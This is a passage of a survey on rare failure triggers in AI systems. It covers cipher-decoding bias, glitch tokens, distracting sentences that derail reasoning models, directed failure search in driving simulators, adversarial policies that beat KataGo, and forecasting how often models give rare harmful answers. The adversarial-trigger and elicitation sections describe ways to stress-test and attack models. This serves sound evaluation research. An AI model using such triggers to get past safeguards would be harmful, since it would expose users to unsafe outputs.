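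McCoy and colleagues' main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each encoded message has only one correct decoding, and the procedure for finding it is the same whether the message is ordinary or absurd. They wrote sets of sentences with high, medium and low probability, and checked that the encoded versions were about equally probable. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones.

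They explain the result with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If a model has mastered the cipher, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so the second factor makes no difference. If it has only partly mastered the cipher, several similar sentences fit to some degree, and the model can output the more common one.

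In one test, the researchers replaced a word in each sentence with an unlikely one of similar spelling. The correct answer to one problem was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own". Suppose that the model's grasp of the cipher makes "owl" fit three times as well as "own", but that "own" is ten times as probable in that sentence. The odds of the right answer are then 3 to 10, a probability of 23%. Across the whole test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the probable but wrong sentence more often than the correct one.

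GPT-4 was so poor at decoding a cipher with a shift of ten, which is rare in online text, that it produced familiar text instead of the correct answer. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Counting gave a similar result. GPT-4 answered 30 when shown either 30 or 29 letters, and 30 is the more common number in writing. Longer lists are harder to count and larger numbers tend to be rarer, so the effects of length and rarity are easy to confuse. To separate them, McCoy and colleagues picked numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours and compared each with the numbers one and two places on either side. The average list length was the same in both groups, but the models were much more accurate when the answer was a common number.

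### Which kind of rarity matters

The same experiments separate three things that can be rare: the answer, the input and the task.

A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places can be used to compare the effects of an improbable input and an improbable answer. The alphabet has 26 letters, so applying the shift twice restores the original text, and encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21%. Decoding turns gibberish into English and encoding does the reverse, so an improbable answer evidently reduced accuracy more than an improbable input.

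The rarity of an input often had little effect. GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, although letters are far more common. Rarity mattered a great deal when the model had to recall a fact about the input. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures whom web pages mention most, but 23% of those they mention least. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the model had to have learned each one separately.

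GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Reversing an order might be harder in itself, so GPT-4 was also tested on sorting numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common. It scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending.

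McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. They stress that rare cases are harder for these models than common ones, but not necessarily impossible. In the original tests, models had to answer straight away, and accuracy can be much higher when a model works through the steps first.

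### Models that reason before answering

OpenAI trained its o1 model to do that. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on a preview version of o1.

The rarity of the task mattered much less for o1, which scored about the same on common and rare versions of all five tasks compared in the original tests. But these tests had become too easy to show a difference. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it again did substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

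The rarity of the answer mattered as much as ever:

| Model | Least probable answers | Most probable answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13% | 51% | 38 points |
| o1-preview | 47% | 92% | 45 points |

o1 decoded far more messages of both kinds, but the gap between them did not shrink. Bayes' rule suggests why a better model can keep the weakness. If the right answer fits 100 times as well as its rival, it wins easily when it is ten times less probable, with odds of ten to one. When it is 1,000 times less probable, the odds are one to ten against it. Greater skill moves the trigger to rarer answers, and a test has to follow it there to detect it.

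Rarity also lengthened o1's reasoning. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it produced far more hidden reasoning text when using the second letters. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this difference. A tight limit on reasoning length might cause errors on the rarer task.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) describes tests in which models answered questions about plausible and implausible sentences with nested clauses. The effect of letting a model reason first varied between models. On easy questions about highly complex sentences, reasoning raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones, which greatly reduced its dependence on plausibility. On hard questions, Claude depended very little on plausibility even without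 reasoning, scoring 18.0% on plausible sentences and 15.6% on implausible ones. With reasoning, it scored 58.8% and 60.8%. For Gemini and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more on plausible sentences.

Researchers still use ciphers to vary how unusual an input is. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) presents a test that varies the cipher's shift and uses both English and nonsense words. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives small open models random strings to decode. Since the strings contain no message, no shift is more plausible than another, and any steady preference for one must come from the model. This experiment therefore measures the prior in Bayes' rule almost in isolation.

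### Tokens that hardly appear in training

In all these experiments, researchers had to guess which inputs or answers would be rare enough to cause problems. For one kind of trigger, they can instead get a list from the model's weights.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary first, from a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. A username that appears often enough in the smaller collection becomes its own token, but if the training data contain almost no examples of it, the model never learns how to process it.

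*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes several ways a model's vocabulary can end up with tokens that rarely occur in text. The method that builds the vocabulary keeps intermediate pieces, so GPT-2's contains "TheNitrome" as well as the longer username "TheNitromeFan", and the shorter piece hardly ever occurs by itself. Rare tokens can also come from a single document. Several long tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, came from one file that demonstrates very long variable names in Java.

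A language model stores an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for every token it can read. In most models, training adjusts the embedding to fit the data only when the token occurs. Many developers also apply weight decay, which moves the numbers slightly towards zero at each training step. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks towards zero, or stays at a starting value that is usually small. To find such tokens, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the size of their embeddings and examine the smallest.

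Some models use the same embeddings for reading and writing, and these need a different measure. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next word. Tokens that are never correct all get pushed the same way, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference u. The distance of token i, with embedding Eᵢ, from this reference is

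1 − (Eᵢ · u) ÷ (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖),

which is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction. A small distance marks a suspect.

The last step is to test the most suspicious tokens on the model. Land and Bartolo took the top 2% and wrote repetitive prompts that would make a model almost certain to produce an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. To see how many tokens they missed by testing only the top 2%, they also tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, a model with public training data. The full test confirmed 191 tokens, and the top 2% contained 175 of them.

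They found such tokens in every model they examined, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The counts depended heavily on whether the vocabulary and the model came from similar data. Some models share a vocabulary but had different training data, which makes for a natural experiment:

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
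| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

The best-known of these tokens, "SolidGoldMagikarp", was among those confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Both models have the same token in their vocabularies, so its spelling cannot explain the difference.

OpenAI's models before GPT-4o misread many of these tokens and then could not distinguish the input from their own wrong version of it. Land and Bartolo had no access to these models' weights, but they already had a list of candidate tokens from other models with the same vocabulary.

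Researchers have since developed other ways to find faulty tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a survey of seven models and 182,517 tokens that used the fact that faulty tokens cluster together. It also describes a newer tool, GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make a model's predictions of what comes next most uncertain. Another tool, GlitchProber, looks for abnormal activity in a model's middle layers, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025).

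Defects caused by under-trained tokens can also be prevented or repaired. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two vocabularies built from the same text. The one whose last tenth was filled with multi-word tokens instead of more word pieces had far fewer under-trained tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

This approach works because a vocabulary is a finite list and each entry has its own numbers in the model. A pedestrian detector has no stored entry for "person half hidden by a van" that an engineer could measure. Even for tokens, the weights show only which ones were rare in training, and those may be common in use. GPT-2 appears never to have learned the carriage return, an invisible character that ends lines in many files made on Windows computers. The character was missing from the training data,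 but a user who pastes in such a file may enter hundreds of copies.

### An ordinary sentence as a trigger

A trigger can be ordinary text. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short sentences such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to mathematics problems. The problems and their answers stayed the same, and any reader would recognise the added sentences as irrelevant.

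One language model proposed the sentences, another, DeepSeek V3, tried to solve the altered problems, and a third judged the results. The researchers then tried the most effective sentences on stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that the sentence about cats more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, and that the triggers together raised it by more than 300%. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* describes this as a tripling, although an increase of 300% is a quadrupling. The harm depends on the original error rate, since quadrupling a rate of 1% raises it only to 4%, but quadrupling a rate of 20% raises it to 80%. The sentences were also selected for their effectiveness, so a random irrelevant remark would probably do less damage.

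Other experiments add distractions without selecting the worst ones. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) generates problems with a controlled amount of irrelevant information, and accuracy falls steadily as the amount grows. *DAGGER* (2026) runs a similar test on mathematics problems in Bangla. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points of accuracy, and a small model without special training in reasoning fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. The most disruptive additions were numbers about other people and details related to the problem's subject. The best of the reasoning models had only eight billion parameters, so the losses may be smaller in the largest models.

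*Lost in the Noise* (2026) looks inside a small reasoning model, which gave much more weight to the irrelevant words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that the distraction caused the errors, but a model already failing for another reason might also give more weight to everything in the problem.

Whether these triggers are rare depends on the distribution. Sentences about cats are common in any large collection of text, but a mathematics problem followed by one is probably rare in training data, since textbook problems seldom contain much irrelevant information. The results therefore show that a trigger can be made of familiar parts, but they do not refute the idea that it has to be rare in training. A trigger can also be common in use, because people who ask for help with a real calculation often include details that turn out not to matter. Experimenters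 can measure how much a distraction lowers accuracy by inserting it, but they have to look at real requests to learn how often it occurs.

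## Directed search for failures in simulation and games

Rajeev and colleagues found their sentence about cats by searching for the distractions that caused the most errors. Testers of cars, robots and game-playing programs also search for failures. Their software uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones that are more likely to end in failure, rather than drawing inputs at random.

### How a search approaches a failure

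The tester first defines a score for how close the system came to failing. For the pedestrian behind the van, this could be the smallest distance between her and the car during a simulated run. A program then proposes a batch of scenes with different walking speeds, van positions and lighting, and runs them. It keeps the scenes with the smallest distances and makes small changes to them for the next batch. If the closest approach falls from 3 metres in the first batch to 1.8 metres in the second, the search is making progress even though the car has not hit anyone. The program repeats these steps until it finds a collision or runs out of time.

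The score that guides a search determines what it can find. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares several scores for testing a model that continues sequences of board game moves, and counts an illegal move as a failure. One attacker plays whichever legal move makes the model most likely to reply illegally. Another plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This leads to unusual positions, but many rare inputs are harmless, so the second attacker may waste tests on positions the model handles well.

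A score that records only whether the car crashed gives the search no direction, because nearly every run gets the same result. A search that keeps only the worst scenes may return many versions of one failure. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the worst example of each kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses it in a method called MADRID, which looks for situations that cause failures in programs that interact with other programs. MADRID does not require training an attacker, and it works on programs of any design.

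### From failures to a real-world rate

A directed search makes failures far more common than they are in use, so the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of risk. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight,

W(x) = P(x) ÷ Q(x),

where P(x) is the probability of input x under the operating distribution and Q(x) is the probability with which the search tried it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs. On average this equals the true rate, the sum over the failure regions, as long as the search has some chance of trying every input that could fail.

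Suppose a trigger has a real probability of 1 in 100,000, but the simulator includes it in one run in ten. Each run with the trigger then has a weight of

(1/100,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/10,000.

If 40 of 1,000 runs fail, and the trigger is present in all 40, the estimated failure rate is 40 × (1/10,000) ÷ 1,000, or four in a million. Random testing would need about ten million runs to produce 40 failures.

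The estimate is proportional to the assumed probability of the trigger. If the trigger really occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the failure rate is 40 in a million, ten times higher than estimated. The simulation would not reveal the mistake, because the same 40 runs would fail either way. More runs would reduce only the error due to chance. With 40 failures, that error is up to about 30%, which is small next to a tenfold error in the trigger's frequency.

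The estimate of four in a million also covers only this trigger, so it is not the system's total failure rate. The other 900 runs each have a weight of about 1.1, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate to about 1,100 in a million. None of them failed, but by the rule of three, that shows only that failures without the trigger occur in fewer than about one run in 300.

### Learning from weaker agents

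A search needs failures to learn from, but a good system produces very few. In the DeepMind study *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this by learning from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same system.

The experiments used two kinds of simulated agent, both trained by trial and error. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes in the median case, so collecting enough falls to learn a pattern from them would have taken longer than training the agent.

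But the humanoid had fallen often early in training, and the researchers used those records to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. For the finished agent, the network only had to rank starting positions roughly correctly, even if its predicted probabilities were inaccurate. To find a failure, the program drew many starting positions from the ordinary distribution, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

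| Median result | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes before a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided episodes before a failure | 5 | 33 |
| Time for random search | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time for guided search, with training of the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting positions that had caused failures during training. This took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid. For one humanoid it never worked, because the agent had learned to handle all the old cases while still failing on others. Developers who retest a model only on its past failures could miss remaining failures in the same way.

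To estimate a failure rate, the researchers combined the predictor with importance sampling. Let f(x) be the chance that the agent fails from starting position x. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of P(x)² × f(x) ÷ Q(x), which is smallest when

Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x).

If two starting positions are equally common, one that causes a fall 1% of the time should get a tenth as many tests as one that always causes a fall. Testing only the worst position would find a failure fastest, but it would leave out most of the risk.

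They checked these estimates against the true rates, which they had measured with five million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid. To come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the guided method needed 750 driving episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the guided method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. This was a 34-fold gain, compared with about 3,100-fold for finding a first failure. Estimating a rate is harder to speed up because the tests have to cover every important kind of failure.

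The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways that resemble the failures of its predecessors. If a new weakness appeared late in training, the predictor would rate the conditions that trigger it as low risk, and the search would seldom test them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would then often be too low, but they argue that a practical number of random tests would usually find no failures. In their comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

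### Traffic trained to cause crashes

A driving simulation can vary in much more than its starting position, since every other vehicle can act differently at every moment. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trained the surrounding traffic to test an automated car. Most simulated vehicles behave like the human drivers in recorded data. At selected moments, a trained neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car.

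In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from a reward. Here the reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and larger crash weights make it more negative. The network can therefore reduce its losses by making the crashes that are most likely in real traffic common in the simulation, because that lowers their weights. This also makes the estimated crash rate precise.

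Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at such tasks because almost all the data came from uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues removed every moment at which a crash was impossible and joined the remaining moments together, a method they call dense learning. In a preliminary task, where the only aim was to cause as many crashes as possible, removing these moments eliminated 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while the same network trained on the full data learned nothing.

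In the main simulation, an automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic but an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a busy German roundabout and fell to about 940-fold for trips of 25 kilometres.

The researchers checked the method by running about 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and three million in the trained traffic. The car crashed in 0.32% of the runs in trained traffic. After weighting, this rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic, 1.58 crashes per ten million runs. The weighted types and severities of crashes also agreed. However, 234 million runs at that rate produce only about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate but leaves only a handful of crashes of each type to compare.

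In one variant of the researchers' method, the final estimate of the crash rate was too low when the traffic network learned from runs it had generated itself. They fixed this by generating all the training runs with a separate policy that never changed.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan. The car drove on an empty track while a computer added virtual vehicles to what the car perceived. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. They compare these with 25 million and 21 million tests in ordinary traffic, more than 100,000 times as many. Those larger figures must be calculated, because nobody could make 25 million test drives on one track. The track results therefore lack the direct check that the simulation had.

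The search varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so it could never produce a low sun or a pedestrian half hidden by a van. Feng and colleagues say that the method could be extended to conditions such as weather, but this would require large amounts of data on how often those conditions occur.

### Whether simulators reproduce rare behaviour

The check with 234 million runs compared two simulations that used the same model of human drivers, so it confirms that the weighted tests give the simulator's crash rate but not that this rate is right. If real drivers brake violently 100 times as often as the model assumes, every crash that starts with violent braking will have a weight 100 times too small.

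In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider errors of this kind common. They know of few traffic simulators that produce crash rates of even the right order of magnitude from driver models fitted to real data. In one recent attempt, the rates became plausible only after a correction of several orders of magnitude. They attribute this to modellers often fitting a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve to the variation in recorded driving, almost all of which is safe. The curve fits ordinary behaviour well, but its tails fall off far too quickly.

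To test this, they trained a network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation of that prediction. They counted how often the actual acceleration was more than five predicted standard deviations away from the prediction. In recordings from the United States, Europe and China, this happened on average about 71,000 times as often as the Gaussian model implied.

They propose a different curve, a shifted power law. If δ is the probability of a deviation larger than σ, then

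δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k),

where a sets the scale and the negative number k sets how slowly the tail falls. With the values fitted to data from Waymo, a robotaxi company, a deviation above five has a probability of about 3%. A Gaussian curve gives about 0.6 in a million. On average, the power law's predictions for such deviations were close to what the recordings showed, and a simulator that used it produced crash rates consistent with real statistics.

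The factor of 71,000 probably exaggerates the error in a well-made Gaussian model. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values beyond five standard deviations from its mean, so 3% is close to the limit. The network's predicted standard deviations were therefore probably too small, and many of the "extreme" deviations may have been fairly ordinary driving. Even so, a model fitted to common behaviour can be badly wrong about rare behaviour without fitting the data noticeably worse. Errors also multiply when they enter the weights at several successive moments. If a crash requires three unusual manoeuvres and the model makes each one ten times too rare, the estimated rate will be 1,000 times too low.

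### How an attacker beat KataGo

Testing in games avoids the problem of realism, because the simulator is the game itself. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Even a short search makes it stronger than any human.

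Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could make only legal moves. It could not see KataGo's network weights, but it could run the network on any position to see which move it would play. The attacker started from random play and learned only from its own moves, first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones. Wins and losses gave it a score to improve, much like the distance to a pedestrian.

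The attacker first found a trivial weakness. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker learned to set up positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed while behind under the computer rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it found a much deeper weakness. The attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a large group that forms a closed ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and could easily save the ring, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

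| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more positions helps KataGo, but searching ten million takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting this weakness.

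People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. For comparison, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Observers had thought even one win would be a success. Shin won the deciding game with steady, cautious play.

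Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained against neither and its search treated both as if they were KataGo. Humans have used the ring to beat both programs and two others.

The defect probably survived because strong players almost never create such positions. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that large rings at risk of capture occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. KataGo learned from games between copies of itself, so its training data contained few examples, and reading them correctly would have done little to improve its results. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Millions more ordinary games would have been a poor test for the defect.

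### Training against the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon became almost useless, losing all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only a little search. But after further training against that version, the attacker still used a ring, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

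Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's ongoing defence, which now included more positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, and Wu had suspected that this led KataGo to learn a way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

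| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

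In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, so it has the information to avoid the mistake. In one such game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24.

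None of the defences removed the weakness, but they made it harder to exploit. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat almost every earlier attacker, and the newly trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program.

The vision transformer result shows that convolutional networks are at least not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likeliest explanation, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strange strategies. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to train attackers with much less computing power so that a defence can be trained against more of them. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

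The rings in the various attacks differ in size, location and contents, but a person sees them all as the same trick, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. The network apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle. Similarly, Alcorn and colleagues found that training on some overturned objects hardly helped with others. The Go results support Koopman's doubt that one repair will remove a whole family of triggers, since even thousands of examples of the same trick were not enough.

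### AI agents as searchers

Training an attacker for each system takes a lot of resources, and someone has to design its reward. Language models can propose tests with fewer resources because they already contain a good deal of information about what can go wrong. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a search tool based on a language model that runs on a laptop and is meant to find triggering conditions as defined in ISO 21448.

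A language model reads the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, then writes a test scene as structured text, with details such as the positions of obstacles and the robot's goal. A second model criticises the scene, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the scene and measures the system's performance. If the measurements reveal an edge case, the first model writes similar scenes; otherwise it tries something new. At the end, the program groups the scenes by their measurements and descriptions to identify the circumstances the failures share. Hodge and colleagues report that the method finds more edge cases and hazards than baseline techniques.

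A related system, SERA, looks for patterns of failure in performance logs and retrieves similar scenes from a database. Both systems automate part of what experts do with checklists and add a simulated test, which checklists lack. A scene that makes a simulated robot crash is better evidence than an expert's suspicion if the simulator is realistic.

These agents do not estimate how often a failure will occur. Estimating that rate by importance sampling requires the real probability of each scene and the probability that the searcher would propose it. Nobody knows the real probability of a scene that a language model invented, and the proposal probability is hard to calculate after several rounds of criticism and revision. For failures of language models, researchers can instead forecast the rate from ordinary, unsteered samples.

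### Inputs that never occur and inputs the search cannot reach

Critics object that directed search finds failures that will never happen in practice. In the preliminary task by Feng and colleagues, where the traffic only had to cause crashes, three vehicles learned to surround the automated car and trap it. Human drivers rarely cooperate like this. A developer who spent months on such cases might neglect more common ones, or even make the car worse at ordinary driving.

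Importance sampling addresses much of this objection because it gives practically impossible scenes a weight close to zero. Testers can also restrict the search beforehand. Uesato and colleagues allowed only starting conditions from the agent's training distribution, so every failure they found could have occurred in normal operation.

But a failure that is rare today may become common once someone learns to cause it. Large rings occurred in fewer than one game of Go in 1,000 when nobody was trying to make them. After Pelrine learned the trick, they occurred in most of Pelrine's games. An estimate based on ordinary play would have been correct at first but soon useless. If people have a reason to defeat a system, whether a failure exists matters more than how often it currently occurs.

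On the road, improbable inputs become probable more often because conditions change than because someone is trying to cause a crash. Engineers can still use the results of a search after such a change, because they can give the same runs new weights without repeating the simulation. If the trigger that caused the 40 failures became as common as one input in 1,000, the estimate would rise to 400 in a million. Engineers could not make this update if they had discarded the failures as too rare to matter.

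The other half of the objection, that a search misses whatever lies outside its search space, is harder to answer. If a simulator has no umbrellas, the search will never find that the detector misses people behind them. Even within its own space, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. A random test that finds no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a directed search that finds none gives no such bound, because it may have looked in the wrong places. This happened in the nine-round arms race. Three of the intermediate attackers did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look safer. The final attacker then beat all three versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

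Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random results if they contain several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing and gives some protection against common failures the guided search has overlooked. It cannot help with rare failures or with anything the simulator leaves out.

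## Forecasting rare language model failures from small samples

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send the released model billions of queries a day. If one query in ten million leads to a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the problem, while users will get about 100 such answers for every billion queries they send. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no failures shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in 1,000. Researchers who forecast rare failures try to learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

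### Elicitation probability

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The same query can therefore lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer another time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a sampled answer to a fixed query shows a given behaviour.

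A query's elicitation probability is more informative than a pass or a fail. If testers sample one answer per query, a query with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and another with one in a billion will almost always both pass, even though the first is a million times more likely to fail. If a small test contains several queries like the first, a large deployment probably contains some that are even more likely to fail.

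Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them into complying, and used another model to judge the answers. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

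| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could account for some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals.

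Testers can measure an elicitation probability in two ways. The first is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in one specific answer, which takes a single run of the model and works even if the answer's probability is one in a billion. But a harmful answer can have many wordings, and this method covers only one. The second is to sample many answers, which covers every wording, but 100 samples are unlikely to include a harmful answer if its probability is far below one in 100. Jones and colleagues mostly used the first method because it requires much less computation.

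### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The forecast starts with m test queries drawn at random from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use. Testers measure the elicitation probability p of each query and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then rank the queries and estimate how rare each high score is. Let S be the share of all queries that score at least as high as a given query. For the i-th highest of m scores, a standard estimate is S = i/(m + 1). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

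log S = aψ + b,

and extend it. The highest score among n queries should be near the score that one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a.

Converting back gives the forecast probability, e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three families of distributions. If the family is the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly a straight line for high scores. The theory does not establish that the Gumbel family fits language models. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, so the case for the line depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

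Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top query in 1,000 has one in 100,000. With natural logarithms, their scores are −2.626 and −2.443, so the score rises by 0.182 when the number of queries grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases bring the top query in 100,000 to a score of −2.079, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.4 in 10,000.

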